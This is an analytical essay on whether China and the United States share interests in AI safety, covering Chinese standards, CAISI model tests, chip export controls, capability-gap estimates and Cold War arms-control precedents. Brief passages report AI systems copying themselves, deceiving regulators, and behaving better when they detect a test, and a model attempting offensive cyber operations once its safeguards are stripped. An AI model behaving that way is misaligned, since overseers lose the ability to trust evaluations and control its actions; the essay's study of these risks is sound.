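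Colville argues in an article for the China Media Project that Chinese officials put the Party's political security first when they talk about AI *anquan*. His main evidence is a set of standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025. Companies must protect their models against 31 main risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body involved in drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

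This matters because other researchers have cited Chinese promises as a sign of agreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on guarding against catastrophe. Colville replies that 10 of the 17 also contributed to the regulator's standards, so they probably understood the word in the regulator's sense. But Sheehan thinks the official meaning has begun to include the dangers that worry foreign experts.

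Colville and Sheehan could both be right, because a government can fear both dissent and accidents. A party that has kept power by controlling information also has reason to be wary of an AI system that nobody controls. Colville himself says that some of the 31 risks match international standards. His evidence shows which danger the regulator put first, but the regulator may still worry a great deal about the others.

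The double meaning causes practical problems. A method for training a model to refuse questions about pathogens can also train it to refuse questions about Taiwan, so an American official might hesitate to share it. Colville adds that Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, counts helping authoritarian governments manipulate information among AI's catastrophic risks. Two governments that promise to cooperate on AI *anquan* may also mean different things by it. A text is more informative when it names a danger, as Xi did when he spoke of losing control.

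American officials also use the word "safety" loosely. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that the second Trump administration has mostly avoided the word. When Bessent used it in a post in spring 2026, he wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was another nation setting the global standard. That statement is about who writes the rules, and he could have made it without fearing AI.

### A comparison of 44 documents

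Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents from the two countries, including regulations, white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They read each in its original language and labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive. Two of them separately rated the countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their differences by discussion. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

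They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on the danger that users are told too little about an AI system and its outputs. The two sides also agreed to some extent on the need for reliable systems, on consulting many groups in society and on using AI to improve safety. These documents were written for domestic readers, so the agreement cannot simply be a show for foreigners.

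The method has some weaknesses. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, although the two countries had roughly equal numbers of relevant passages. The team did not formally measure how consistently its members applied the labels. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, so part of the American policy in the comparison is no longer in force.

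Similar wording does not always mean similar goals. The finding on transparency draws partly on TC260-003, a Chinese safety standard that appears to be an earlier version of the standards Colville criticises. Siddiqui's team cites the standard's rules on what companies must tell users, while Colville objects to the political tests. The same set of rules can therefore support either side of the argument about *anquan*.

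The overlap is mostly about making AI products open and dependable, which any government might want for its own consumers, so it favours the parallel-interest reading. It is weak evidence on whether Beijing or Washington would accept a limit on its most capable models, because making models reliable can also help companies sell more of them.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American officials often justify rapid AI development by saying that China is racing too. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to acquire AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise AGI's importance and wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a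 Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), attributes the rapid growth of AI investment in the United States and China to AI's potential to increase a state's power.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke disagree. They wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and that nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the race to AGI is between American companies, and that these companies use the threat of China to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues share these doubts but are more guarded. They wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

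The Transformer article adds several details:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for using AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through the economy.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore.
- The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less dramatic.
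- The government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a serious state project would need.
- Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These accounts are not independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which Rendall's team also cites. Public plans would also omit a secret programme. But Beijing uses plans like AI+ to tell provinces and companies what to work on, so it would be odd to leave the country's main goal out of one.

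It is harder to say why China isn't racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, such as strong industry and plentiful data. Transformer also attributes the approach to a shortage of advanced chips and capital. If the shortage is the main reason, China's plans reflect its limits rather than its preferences, and it might start racing if it obtained more chips. In that case, McGuire could accept every fact listed above and still recommend tighter export controls. But if Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is coming soon or don't much want it, American warnings about a race could help create one, as Rendall's team fears.

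There have been signs of change since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. Xiao reports that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have recently discussed AGI, safety testing and responsible release in public. Company leaders don't set national goals, though, and Beijing may still treat AI mainly as an economic tool.

People on both sides also use "race" for two different contests, one to lead in using and selling AI and the other to build superintelligence. The evidence that China is in the first is strong, because its government says so, but there is little evidence that it is in the second. A state competing only to use and sell AI could agree to limits on superintelligence and give up little that it currently plans to build.

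### Testimony from unofficial talks

Scientists from both countries have agreed on more alarming statements than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track II meetings, first produced the Ditchley Statement, which calls for coordinated global action on AI risks. The later Beijing Statement proposes "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Siddiqui and colleagues give two examples of crossing these lines, an AI copying itself without human approval and an AI deceiving regulators.

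Some of the Chinese scientists who share these fears have official connections. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which experts launched in 2025 with government support. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, according to MIRI. Beijing apparently doesn't bar people with such views from prominent posts. Colville cautions that scientists may be sincere but unable to influence the government, which can benefit abroad from their reputations.

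The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has also dealt with military AI, and Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes contributions from members of both delegations. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote for China-US Focus in June 2026 that the two powers should look at military AI through "the dual lenses of competition and cooperation" and share responsibility for preventing technical and operational loss of control. An expert can evidently accept both the competition and shared-risk readings, and perhaps officials can too.

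The most useful testimony may be about how one side's words affect the other. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the AI conference when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a mechanism that the race models leave out, in which a statement written for Americans weakens the Chinese officials and scientists most inclined to cooperate.

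### Audience and censorship

Participants in Track II talks do not speak freely either. Xiao writes that they need places where they can disagree without risking political or regulatory trouble, damage to their reputations or difficulties with future travel. A Chinese scientist who thinks his government is ignoring a danger has more to lose by saying so, but an American who defends cooperation also takes a risk. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

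Chinese censorship makes published warnings hard to interpret. When a newspaper reports a scientist's fear of extinction, the authorities probably consider the fear acceptable, or even useful, but they don't necessarily share it. The absence of public criticism is even less informative, because an official who wanted stricter limits on Chinese companies might say so only in private.

American texts have a different weakness. Nobody has to approve them, but many of their writers want something from Washington. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in the capital you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Some American talk of a race therefore reflects what persuades Congress, and a Chinese analyst who took all of it as state policy would overestimate how united Washington is.

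A statement is better evidence when the audience would rather not hear it. *The Science of Military Strategy* told Chinese officers that arms control could serve China, which is more persuasive than the same claim in a diplomat's speech. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet said anything comparable about AI. To do so, Trump would have to tell his supporters that American companies should slow down. Xi might have to tell provincial officials that they could miss the government's 70 percent AI adoption target for the sake of safety.

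## Conduct at home and in the chip trade

A government can urge safety on other countries more easily than it can make its own companies delay a product, turn away a customer or pay for tests. China and the United States have both imposed requirements like these on their companies, though mostly for reasons other than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### China's rules for its own developers

Chinese companies have to register their AI models with the government and test them. Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive in the world and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. The first rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the government's control of information online. Regulators have since used the same system to require labels on AI-generated content and to set strict rules for companion chatbots. They are also starting to develop safeguards for AI agents, which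 carry out tasks on their own.

The most detailed requirements are in three national standards that took effect in November 2025. The government only recommends them, but AI Safety in China describes them as compulsory in practice, because companies must submit keyword lists and test sets when they register. The standards list 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights, and dangers specific to certain fields. Colville criticised the list for putting politics first.

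An early preparatory document for the standards also mentioned AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The drafters dropped that passage and never restored it. They finished a year before Mythos appeared and may have thought such dangers too remote for a standard on current products. A company can apparently comply with the standards without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

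The standards are also fairly easy to meet. Companies must give a model further training on at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 for all 31, which is not much for a large developer. The final version also cut the required share of safety examples in human-labelled training data from 30 percent to 3 percent. A general AI law has become less urgent for the government. It promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in the 2025 plan it referred only to advancing legislation for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led an expert draft of the law, says the government now prefers small, fast and targeted rules.

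Chinese developers publish much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Z.ai reported strong coding results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 but nothing on its cyberattack abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. CAISI ran those tests itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers simply gave it a software flaw and asked for a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The test checked whether the model would answer and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

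Chinese academics do study the dangers that the standards leave out. A group at Fudan University found that more capable models are more likely to behave well when they detect a test. Another group, from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reported a training method that reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 percent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the expert body set up in 2025, could bring such work to developers, but companies register their products with the government and don't need the association's approval.

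China's rules therefore show that Beijing will burden its companies to control information, but they are weak evidence that it would burden them to prevent a catastrophe.

### American testing

The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025. The new office is still the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI, but NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, also calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI must evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. It must also assess the state of international competition, the spread of foreign AI systems and the risk of foreign influence through them.

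One office thus looks for dangers in AI models and also tracks which country is ahead, as the competition reading predicts of a leading state. The tests can still be useful for safety. A bank or hospital considering GLM-5.2 would want to know how easily attackers could hijack it, whatever the testers' motives.

American developers cooperate with CAISI to some extent. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared the Chinese model with versions of Mythos, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their outer safeguards switched off. It could hardly have obtained those versions without help from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cooperating takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy. But CAISI doesn't license models, so a poor result does not by itself stop a release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but wouldn't break the law.

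Competition with China gives American officials a reason to limit AI regulation. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its strong Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Chinese developers have more compulsory duties, but American developers seem to do more about catastrophic misuse, mostly by choice. CAISI's biology results also suggest this. They are better evidence about the companies than about the two governments, neither of which has made its developers accept a long delay to rule out a catastrophe.

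### Export controls, tightened and relaxed

Washington has been much more willing to impose costs on American companies by restricting their chip sales to China, though its policy has been inconsistent.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. The list then included about 1,100 Chinese entities, and China's Commerce Ministry called the change "extremely egregious", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, the United States suspended the change for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it.

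In January 2026 the same bureau made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse export licences for them, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application on its merits. Under the text in the Federal Register, a seller's exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and may not use factory capacity that American customers need. Buyers must also screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

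A government that considered every advanced chip in China an intolerable danger would have done neither of these things. Washington evidently also values the sales and the concessions it can get in trade talks. Trump still seemed to want both in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that he appeared keen there to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from less advanced ones that American companies could keep selling.

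### The November 2026 rule

The rule Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen summit deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier controls covered chip shipments, but a Chinese company could still train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. These figures imply about 16,000 and 36,000 units per chip respectively, so they are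 compatible if VOA means a newer chip. By either estimate, the threshold is well below what leading developers use to train a frontier model.

The rule anticipates several ways around it:

- Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't split its work among small sites, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Access through an intermediary counts too. A data centre also needs permission if it starts serving a Chinese company with chips that it already has.
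- If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
- Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement.

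The ban is partial. Officials will review applications from data centres case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the computing that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts is exempt. The rule also repeals a Biden-era regulation on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Washington had never enforced that regulation, so the repeal probably changes little. But a government mainly worried about dangerous models reaching the wrong hands might have kept a control on the models.

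China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry disputed in its statement that Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which Beijing considers normal trade.

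The rule's stated aim is to protect American security by stopping companies from getting around existing limits. Some observers think domestic politics explains the timing. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia earlier in November. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy around Huang drove the new rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, blamed political pressure and power struggles between departments. Chen has an obvious reason to belittle the rule, and Doshi served the other party, but their agreement is notable. There was also pressure from Congress, where Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China.

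The rule is still good evidence that Washington will give up sales to protect its lead in AI. The scandal may explain why the rule appeared in November, but the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

### Smuggling

McGuire describes smuggling as part of an "aggressive campaign" by Beijing to steal American AI technology. He lists buying chips, renting them through the cloud and smuggling them through third countries as loopholes in the controls, but only smuggling was plainly illegal at the time. The legal trade was large. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud providers. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the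 start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

There is less public evidence of smuggling itself. McGuire names no case. In the November rule, the Commerce Department says only that five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The most specific allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. The US government reportedly considered blacklisting the company, but officials disagreed about how to deal with it. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Megaspeed was under scrutiny for suspected smuggling, and that Huang resigned amid revelations about his relationship with one of its former executives. American authorities reportedly believe that Chinese intelligence recruited her. China rejects that report, and Trump played it down.

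If investigators prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips, that would show that Chinese buyers were willing to break American law to get them. This would be unsurprising, because the chips are scarce and valuable. McGuire's stronger claim would also require evidence that the Chinese government organised the smuggling or knowingly allowed it.

Beijing also wants Chinese companies to make better chips, and Huawei, the national champion, is trying to catch up with Nvidia. Any country that depends on a rival for an important product has a reason to develop its own supply, so the chip effort is weak evidence of what Beijing wants from safety talks.

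### Distillation

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. The agencies called the distillation "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). McGuire had made a similar accusation months earlier.

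A joint statement by three agencies carries more weight than a commentator's claim, but outsiders will find it hard to check. The records of who queried the American models belong to the companies that run them, which compete with the accused developers. The agencies blamed developers, a narrower charge than McGuire's claim about the Chinese government.

Distillation is also unlikely to explain all of China's progress. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, described Kimi K3 as a genuinely capable model. NDTV reports that others saw it as a sign that Chinese companies were no longer simply copying American systems. Sheehan says Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power.

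If the accusation is true, it matters for safety as well as competition, because a developer that copies a model's abilities won't necessarily copy its safeguards.

### How far behind is China?

McGuire wrote in spring 2026 that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. Other estimates from that year range from two months to a year.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | China and the United States generally | 8 months |
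| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Center for a New American Security | Advanced Chinese AI systems | 3 to 12 months |

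The British figures come from Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. The widest range comes from a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

McGuire's figure matches the one that CAISI (2026) published for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI gave many models the same tasks and then estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together, much as some exam boards do with students and questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is

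p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with a score similar to DeepSeek V4's and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

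The measured gap between the models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In mathematics DeepSeek V4 almost equals GPT-5.5, with 97 percent against 100 on one contest, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent against 78. DeepSeek's own report gets a gap of two months because it covers tests on which V4 does well. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used unpublished problems that developers would find hard to train for. CAISI's figure is therefore more believable as an overall measure, even though the office's job includes promoting American leadership.

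Measuring the gap in percentages can be more misleading than measuring it in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent. The two models are also three percentage points apart on that mathematics contest, but only because both scored close to the maximum.

The British institute also found that the gap was somewhat longer on extended cyberattacks than on narrow skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it six or seven times. A country that is four months behind on short tasks may be further behind on an operation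 that could do serious damage. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

The date of an estimate also matters because both countries release models in bursts. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one ranking in July and ninth by September, after several American companies had released new models. An estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will usually look better for China than one made two months later.

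Analysts disagree on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart in May showed American models pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index by Artificial Analysis that showed a roughly constant gap. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's later figures count somewhat against that, because they put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 had been. The British institute found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but it looked only at the cyber skills of models that anyone can download. McGuire's estimate of eight months was reasonable when he wrote it, but by July it was probably a little too long for the best Chinese models, at least in overall ability and short cyber tasks.

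#### The 2 percent figure

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though McGuire expects China to make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. That figure covers only what China produces, and Chinese companies also use chips they have bought, rented or obtained illegally. Under the January rule, a single American product could go to China in up to half the quantity shipped to American customers. Distillation and efficient methods also reduce the computing power a developer needs.

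The eight-month figure describes the models that Chinese companies have built, while the 2 percent figure describes how much computing power they could count on if they lost all access to foreign chips. The second would matter more if Washington strictly enforced its November rule. Running a model for millions of customers also takes many chips, so a shortage could hurt Chinese companies in the market before it affected their test results.

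### Fear of accidents and fear of falling behind

A government can require safety tests because it fears accidents and also buy chips because it fears falling behind. Chinese companies' demand for American chips is therefore poor evidence that Beijing is insincere about safety, and the registration system doesn't do much to show that it would give up a chance to catch up. Only a case in which the government had to choose between safety and catching up would show which fear is stronger.

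The release of model weights could become such a case. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. This attracts foreign businesses and helps Chinese companies compete with richer American rivals. Users can also remove the safeguards. When CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days.

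Chinese experts know that people could misuse open models by stripping out the safeguards. Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin, who warned of this, proposed in 2025 that developers of open models should be exempt from some legal liability only if they published risk assessments, built in safeguards and made no profit from the models. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing models with dangerous cyber abilities, the companies would lose foreign users and China would lose some influence in developing countries. Such a ban would therefore be stronger evidence that Beijing fears the risks than anything in the 2025 standards, although Beijing might also restrict publication to keep foreigners from copying Chinese work.

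American chip controls can also fit either motive, security competition or shared risk reduction. Given how Chinese models performed in these tests, an official who feared accidents might well want Chinese developers to have fewer chips. But in January the United States agreed to consider selling them more. It asked about American supply, military uses and remote access, but did not make the sales depend on safety tests of the models the buyers would train.

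## The history of arms control

Supporters and skeptics of AI talks with China both cite the Cold War. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while still enemies, and that such cooperation usually begins with sustained dialogue. McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, points to years of fruitless nuclear talks and to China's refusal to limit its weapons. The old cases are better evidence of motive than the AI talks in one respect, because archives, defectors and memoirs have since revealed much of what governments were doing while they negotiated.

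### The test ban, 1958 to 1963

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world, and public alarm pushed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to discuss a ban. The talks began in July 1958, when scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to decide whether monitors could detect a secret test. By late August they had agreed that about 180 stations could pick up most explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were the hardest to identify because seismometers also pick up earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

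Political talks opened on 31 October, and within days all three countries had stopped testing. But American underground tests that autumn had produced weaker seismic signals than the scientists expected, and the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken the signals further. The US government concluded that a ban would need more monitoring, which the Soviet government saw as reopening a settled question. The new data were real, but the American weapons laboratories also had reason to welcome them because they opposed a ban.

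The two sides then argued for years about how many inspections to allow. The Americans and British at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and returned with an offer of two or three in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. That spring, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed the Americans would settle for that.

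In the 1963 test-ban talks, the difference between three and seven inspections a year probably mattered less to the scientists than to the politicians. President John F. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev called inspection espionage, and he had something to hide, because he had boasted of missiles he didn't have. A state can therefore refuse inspectors to hide its weakness. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think fears of this kind help explain why arms control is so rare.

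The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years with no agreed way to check it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

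In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory, so they no longer needed to agree on inspections. The treaty did not cover underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

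The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty fits the shared-risk reading fairly well. It greatly reduced fallout, which harmed everyone, and ended the tests of very large bombs that had caused much of it. But neither side had to stop developing weapons. Kennedy also hoped to keep China from getting the bomb, and he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help. The two rivals may have used the treaty both to reduce a common danger and to compete with a third country.

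### Did it take the Cuban missile crisis?

The Antarctic Treaty is a counterexample to McGuire's claim that US–Russian nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis of October 1962. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959. It bans nuclear explosions and military bases in Antarctica, and it lets observers from each of those countries visit any station at any time. American observers visited Soviet stations there in early 1964.

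McGuire could fairly reply that this treaty was about territory and science, that a dozen countries negotiated it, and that neither superpower kept nuclear weapons in Antarctica. Moscow gave up very little there, and it went on resisting inspectors at home. But it accepted inspection without notice in a place where it had no secrets to protect, which suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspection itself.

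The test-ban talks had produced more than McGuire acknowledges. In April 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to start with a ban on atmospheric tests and leave underground ones for later. The Americans and British proposed a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev rejected both. The treaty he agreed to in 1963 was close to what he had already turned down, so its terms can't have come from the crisis, though the crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to accept them.

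Even the limited test ban of 1963 took time, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept arguing over inspections for months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev's open quarrel with China may have given him another reason to settle with the West.

A narrower version of McGuire's claim is true. Before the Cuban missile crisis, no treaty limited Soviet or American weapons, or tests on either country's own soil. McGuire uses the claim to explain why China, which never had such a scare, bargains less seriously than the superpowers did. But by the time of the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev already had more than four years of technical work and a finished draft treaty. McGuire grants that AI talks could lay the foundation for later negotiations, and the test ban is a good example.

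### A treaty without inspections

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them cheaply. This is a clear case of a state limiting its weapons because doing so served its own interests.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, along with the United States and Britain. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

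Moscow then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of seemingly civilian laboratories and factories, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The truth emerged slowly through defectors and scientific investigation, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

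The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it, so its signature was not evidence of good faith. Its motive is less clear. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons too. If Soviet leaders believed this, they may have been acting partly out of fear, as in the security dilemma. The lack of inspections hurt both sides, because the Americans had stopped but could not prove it.

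### SALT and rough parity

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country checked the other with its own satellites, which could count missile silos.

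The two governments wanted different things. The Soviet Union was building land-based missiles quickly, and Washington wanted it to stop. The Americans were not building more launchers, and a Congress tired of the Vietnam War was unlikely to pay for many. Moscow wanted recognition as an equal, and it worried about American missile defences because the Americans had better technology. At a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had defended missile defences as a way to save lives, but Soviet negotiators became keener to limit them after the Nixon administration started a system of its own.

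Both sides also wanted to avoid paying for a race to build defences that more missiles could overwhelm. They therefore shared an interest in the ABM Treaty, though each had a competitive interest in stopping whatever the other did best.

Rough parity made the bargain possible. The Soviet Union caught up in land-based missiles around 1970, and a freeze before then would have locked it into second place. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers built or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones. The United States was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile, so each side had a lead it could set against the other's.

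This history supports McGuire's expectation that China will refuse limits until it has caught up. It gives less support to his remedy of widening the gap until Beijing wants to negotiate. The Soviet Union did sign the 1963 test ban while it was far behind, but the treaty didn't stop it from catching up.

The ABM Treaty also shows that a dispute about compliance can take years to resolve, even when each side can observe the other. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed such radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989. Another part of the Soviet state had broken the treaty its negotiators signed, even though satellites could check compliance.

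### Locks for a rival's weapons

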